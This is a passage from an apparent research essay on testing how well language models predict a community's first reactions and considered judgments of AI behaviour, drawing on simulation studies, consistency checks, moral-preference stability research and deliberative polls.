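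With only 22 questions, the plausible range for the 0.71 is 0.34 to 0.90. The new questions also came from the same survey of the same area as the 258 earlier answers in each prompt. Some predictions were still far off. The simulation estimated that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, but the real figure was 37.5%.

Imam's European simulation shows what happens at greater distances. The table gives the error, measured as total variation distance, before and after his model adjusts the national answer for a particular group.

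| Source of the test questions | Error of the unadjusted national answer | Error of Imam's model |
|---|---|---|
| 278 new questions, almost all from survey families in the training data | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| A social attitudes survey outside the main training data | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| A transit operator's passenger survey | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| A study of attitudes to migration | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Travel surveys | 10.1% | 10.8% |

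The model's adjustments helped on new questions from familiar survey families but made the estimates slightly worse on every other source, though the difference for the travel surveys could be due to chance. General-purpose models did better on new wording. On a separate sample of 1,000 group results for new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated national opinion without starting from national answers. They built 1,000 simulated adults from census records, estimated each one's political attitudes from about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 give the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The simulation differed from real opinion by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on voting for Congress, about as close as a repeat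 poll of 1,000 people. It differed by 11.0 points on a question about the federal budget and 12.8 points on whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the average error.

Verasight, the company that published the study, sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulations look poor. This casts less doubt on the gap between questions than on the overall verdict, because the same method produced both the small errors and the large ones. The questions differ in more than newness, though. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in the two answers they predicted best, so those questions were easy as well as familiar. The Venezuela question was hard partly because the events took place after the model's training. A forum model would have the same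 problem if its training data didn't cover a scandal caused by a school-alert assistant.

### From principles to particular AI responses

Consultations often collect principles, such as "an AI should respect teenagers' privacy", and leave a model to apply them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well people's stated priorities predict their ratings of particular responses. In their data, 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, including safety, factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

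Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text of the response, for example by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety. People who said a quality mattered more to them didn't reliably rate responses higher for having it. But when the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of which models were safe or factual, people who cared more about a quality did rate models with a reputation for it more highly. So stated priorities were somewhat related to people's judgments, but the relation was hard to detect from the text alone.

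People's stated priorities also didn't help predict their choices. A general model with no information about the individual predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher with 65.8% accuracy. Adding the person's stated priorities changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method. Adding the person's comments about other responses raised it by 0.13 points, and using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Response length was one of the strongest influences on ratings, but the survey of priorities hadn't covered it.

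The responses came from late-2023 models, and people rated their quality, not whether an AI should be allowed to act in some way. The study also compared people with one another, so a principle that nearly all parents share might still predict the forum's average judgment. Still, the study gives the moderators a reason to collect ratings and comments on concrete cases instead of relying on principles alone.

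Published opinions on an issue may also fail to predict how people judge an AI's handling of it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 participants rated AI responses on 20 political issues. For every issue, at least one response had an approval score above 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, among both conservatives and liberals. A model can therefore easily be wrong if it predicts that two groups will disagree about a response because they disagree about the issue.

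No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have withheld whole categories of AI behavior and scored predictions of how the public would judge them. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) comes closest, with ratings of 20 ways of treating an AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Thanking an assistant averaged 6.01, and a business requiring its employees to treat AI systems with courtesy averaged 4.45. Researchers could withhold the ratings of what organizations do and predict them from the ratings of what individuals do, but this would test predictions about how people treat AI, not how AI behaves.

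### Checks that need no human answers

Even if nobody has rated a new behavior, the moderators can look for predictions that can't be right. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two kinds of test and try them on ratings of how harmful various claims are to particular groups.

The first kind checks logical consistency. If a model predicts average ratings for men, for women and for people in general, the general average has to lie between the other two:

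average for everyone = q × (average for men) + (1 − q) × (average for women),

where q is a share between 0 and 1. A stricter version requires the same q for every claim on a topic, because the mix of men and women in a population doesn't change from one claim to the next. Most models failed. The researchers ran 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt wording, and only 12 met the first requirement at a standard of 80% of claims. Only 19 were compatible with a fixed q.

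The forum's moderators know how many members are parents of teenagers, so they can use an even stricter test. If the model predicts that 40% of the 10,000 parents of teenagers and 80% of the other 10,000 members approve of something, its prediction for the whole forum must be 60%.

The second kind of test compares predictions with what informed people expect. Men and women should hardly differ on the harmfulness of "a circle is round" but should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. The test takes little effort and seems informative, because the size of a model's gender gaps on these clear-cut topics was related to the direction of its errors when Neumann and colleagues compared its predictions with a small human survey.

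Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Models A and B, which hid or reversed the difference between parents of teenagers and other parents, would both pass the consistency test, because their predictions for the two groups average 60%. Training GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of 40 claims made it meet all the expectations but lowered its score on the first consistency requirement, so a model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other. Expectations are also hardest to form in the cases where the moderators most need them. For example, few people could say with confidence how parents of teenagers and other parents would differ on an assistant that emails schools.

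### A test that fits the claim

A convincing test of predictions about new behaviors starts with a list of the cases the claim covers. Hullman and colleagues point out that memorization stops being a problem if researchers define the full list and draw the tested cases from it at random. The sample will contain about the same proportion of memorized cases as the list, so its average error is a fair estimate for the whole list.

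The list of behaviors can be the assistant's log if it is already in use, or the moderators can build the list by combining features if the assistant doesn't exist yet. For example, four kinds of information, five possible recipients and three levels of permission give 60 cases, including an unauthorized email to a school about bullying. The estimate applies to the average of those 60 cases, not to individual cases or to behaviors missing from the list.

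Next, the moderators should finalize their predictions before anyone rates the cases. Bafna and colleagues finalized theirs in the short period after a questionnaire was final and before the interviews began. The moderators would register the model version, the prompt, every prediction, the baseline and the passing score. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the predictions lets anyone confirm later that they haven't changed. Imam published one for a forecast of how passengers will respond to a metro closure that hasn't happened yet. The moderators then survey a new random panel, which tests the model on new members and new cases at once.

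Most of the useful information will come from contested cases, where a modest error reverses the predicted majority verdict. If the assistant's log contains 2,000 actions and the panel can rate 100, a purely random sample may include few contested cases, so the moderators can deliberately include more and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

| Predicted approval | Actions in the log | Actions rated | Average error | Majority verdict wrong |
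|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% or above 70% | 1,600 | 50 | 4 points | 2% |
| 30% to 70% | 400 | 50 | 12 points | 30% |
| Whole log, reweighted | 2,000 | 100 | 5.6 points | 7.6% |

The last row weights the first group at 80% and the second at 20%, their shares of the log. Without this reweighting, the model would seem to get 16% of majority verdicts wrong, about twice the true rate. The moderators have to sort the actions by the model's prediction because they don't know the panel's answers yet. They also need to keep sampling the actions for which the model predicts near-unanimity, because only those ratings can reveal which of these actions divide the forum.

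The test needs repeating whenever the model or prompt changes. Shor and colleagues found that giving a model the same facts about respondents in a different order could shift its estimates of public opinion by ten points or more. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, newer models didn't reliably reduce the errors and sometimes increased them. Each round of testing also needs fresh cases, because once the moderators publish the old ones with their ratings, the next model may train on them.

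## Should the test use first reactions or considered judgments?

The panel will probably rate each case in a few seconds, however well the moderators choose the cases. A mother who reads one sentence about an assistant that emails a school may approve because she hates bullying. She might object after an evening with other parents, including one whose son had a worse time once the school stepped in. Suppose 60% of the forum would approve at first, and 48% after reading a briefing and talking it over. A model that predicts 60% is right about members' first reactions but wrong about their considered judgments. If the test uses quick ratings, a model that predicts 48% would fail, even if the model's users wanted to know what members would think on reflection.

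Held-out ratings usually record first reactions, but many people who want AI to follow a community's judgment mean its considered judgment. The best-known way to measure considered judgments is a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts with competing views, and then survey them again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* argues that the method makes people weigh an issue's complexity instead of giving "a knee-jerk reaction". Meta has used it to consult 1,545 people in four countries about how chatbots should behave (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024).

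### How often people reverse their own moral choices

People's first reactions can change even when they learn nothing new. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, who each answered at least 300 questions.

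On pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three divisive pairs in the second study, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. They would look less consistent on a retest, because someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time gives different answers on the test and retest 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

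Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Haste.** People who answer carelessly should be less stable, but excluding fast answers made no significant difference. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1.
- **Too much to compare.** The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain the reversals. One easy pair differed on five features, as did all three divisive pairs, and participants were 99% stable on it.
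- **Close calls.** The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. Among the divisive pairs, the closer the two scores were, the less stable the choice (a correlation of 0.43).

The last explanation has the best support, though the study can't show that close calls cause reversals. It is also a problem for anyone training a model, because close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

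The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The gap is small partly because the models of different people were each trained on all of a person's sessions and so contained less random error. A better reference is an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule. Models trained on this participant's separate sessions agreed 88% of the time, so limited data accounts for more than half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person.

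Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking people once is enough when their preferences are clear or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. They say that policy on decisions as grave as who gets a kidney should not rest on studies done without checking whether people's answers change.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, they departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time. Models trained on each person's own choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some participants also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices alone can't show whether they were tired, in which case a model should ignore the change, or had worked out what mattered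 to them, in which case it should follow their later answers.

One option is to build models around the preferences that last. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, using data from the same kidney survey. They kept the unstable answers and gave a model of the whole group an extra input, which recorded how consistently each participant had chosen the same patient. This had almost no effect on accuracy. Across two datasets and three kinds of model, accuracy rose in four of six comparisons and fell in two, with changes ranging from −0.66 to +0.21 points. The test would have been poor at detecting a benefit, because it scored the models on a random fifth of the same answers, including any slips.

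### Two tests against real deliberative polls

None of the kidney studies had participants learn new information or talk to one another. Two 2026 papers tested whether models can predict what happens when people do both.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 US registered voters. They had five models play these voters from 13 demographic facts each, and answer survey questions before and after reading a balanced briefing. Two models played all 526 voters and the other three played 100. The most revealing questions asked people to rate statements about their political opponents from 0 to 10. The table shows how the average ratings changed.

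| Statement about opponents | Real voters | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| They have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
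| Average with "good reasons" reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

The real voters became less hostile, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile. Those of Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by more than the real voters did. DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab report that the three overshooting models moved five to seven times as far as people did. Most of that ratio comes from how the study averaged the statements. Agreeing that opponents have good reasons is friendly, while agreeing with the other four statements is hostile, so voters' increased agreement with the friendly statement cancels out much of their decreased agreement with the rest. With that item reversed, as in the last row, Gemini's shift is about twice the human shift. GPT-5.1's error remains after this correction.

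Wali and Tayyab acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The voters had discussions and heard from experts, but in the main test the models only read the briefing. Unrelated text also affected the models' ratings. When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on topics such as pasta and chess, the ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini both fell by 0.75 points. Without that check, a drop after reading the briefing would have looked like the effect of its arguments.

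*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) included discussion among the simulated citizens. Its benchmark was South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered before receiving information, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from first-round survey records and matched them to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent had a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions.

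The table gives the share in favor of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
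| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

Only Claude Haiku 5.5's initial answers were within sampling error of the panel's. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result, although every model could state the real result when asked directly. The agents ended with similar views whether or not they could see one another's arguments, so most of the change in their views wasn't a response to discussion. The models did better at predicting differences between groups. Where two groups of real respondents clearly differed at the start, each model identified the more favorable group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons.

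A prediction that the panel's opinion wouldn't change would have missed the final share by 2.2 points, while the closest simulated discussion missed it by 10.1. The researchers ran all six models with reasoning turned off and gave them a much more limited process than the panel had, so stronger models with fuller materials might do better.

In the real panel, support for resuming construction barely changed among people who had a view, going from 57% to 59%, but the share who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation mostly led undecided people to form a view. If the moderators force every parent to answer "approve" or "reject" before a discussion, they will miss a change of this kind.

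### What a test of considered judgments requires

Some forum members who contradict themselves on a retest have changed their minds, and a discussion between the two rounds would cause more changes of mind. Suppose the discussion raises the share of members who contradict themselves from 18% to 28%. Treating all 28% as noise would lower the estimated accuracy of a perfect predictor from 90% to 83%. A model that was right 83% of the time would then look perfect, though it might be missing changes of mind that a better model could predict. To find the highest accuracy a model could reach on considered judgments, the moderators should ask members twice after the discussion, with no further discussion in between.

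If considered judgments are the target, the held-out ratings must come from people who have deliberated. The moderators also need a comparison group that hasn't deliberated, because opinions can shift for other reasons, such as a news story about an AI that leaked school records. They could choose 200 members at random and randomly assign half to a weekend of briefing and discussion. Both groups would rate the held-out cases before and after that weekend.

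| Group | Approval before | Approval after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who deliberate | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Members who don't | 60% | 57% | −3 points |

The discussion accounts for 9 of the 12 points of change. The organizers of Meta's chatbot forum made the same kind of comparison with a control group (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The moderators then score the model against the 48%, next to a baseline that predicts no change from first reactions. If the model predicts 52%, it misses by 4 points, and the baseline misses by 12.

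Measuring the 9-point difference precisely is expensive because it takes many participants. With 100 members in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points, and reducing it to 5 would take nearly 700 members per group. The true margin is wider because members of the same discussion group influence one another.

Having members discuss the cases with a chatbot would be cheaper. Hewitt and colleagues found that average opinion changes in their chatbot experiment tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. They found no such link in the group that had talked about travel. But the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the chatbot conversations didn't narrow it. Chatbots can also steer people's views, so a model might end up predicting opinions that another model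 had helped to form.

### The case for first reactions

Opponents of using considered judgments object that a community has no single considered judgment. The result of a deliberation depends on who writes the briefing, who moderates and who takes part. Hewitt and colleagues, who favor deliberative polls as a standard, concede that choosing what goes into a briefing can't be done from a "view from nowhere". A briefing on the assistant that emails schools could open with a child whom an early warning saved, or with a family wrongly accused, and the two might produce different majorities. The mix of participants matters because, according to a finding by Cass Sunstein cited in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together. Results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their comparison because the relevant facts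 had changed since the last poll.

Opponents also point out that few members deliberate. If 100 parents spend a weekend on the question and conclude that the assistant shouldn't email schools, the other 19,900 will keep their first reactions, and most of them will wonder why the moderators banned something they like. Quick ratings are the right test for predicting complaints or the result of a forum vote.

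The most serious objection to using considered judgments is that a developer can excuse any error by appealing to judgments nobody has measured. If a model predicts 48% and a survey finds 60%, its developer can always say that the members hadn't thought about it enough, so no survey could count against the model.

That is a good reason to reject vague claims about what people would "really" think, but considered judgments can still be tested if the moderators specify the process in advance, including the briefing, the length of the discussion, the moderators' instructions and the date. The model can then predict, for example, that 48% would approve after this process, and a panel can prove that prediction wrong. The moderators can also measure how much the briefing matters by giving two groups different ones, written by people on opposite sides of the issue. If the groups end up 3 points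 apart, the choice of briefing makes little difference. If they end up 20 points apart, a model's single figure for the forum's considered judgment doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice.
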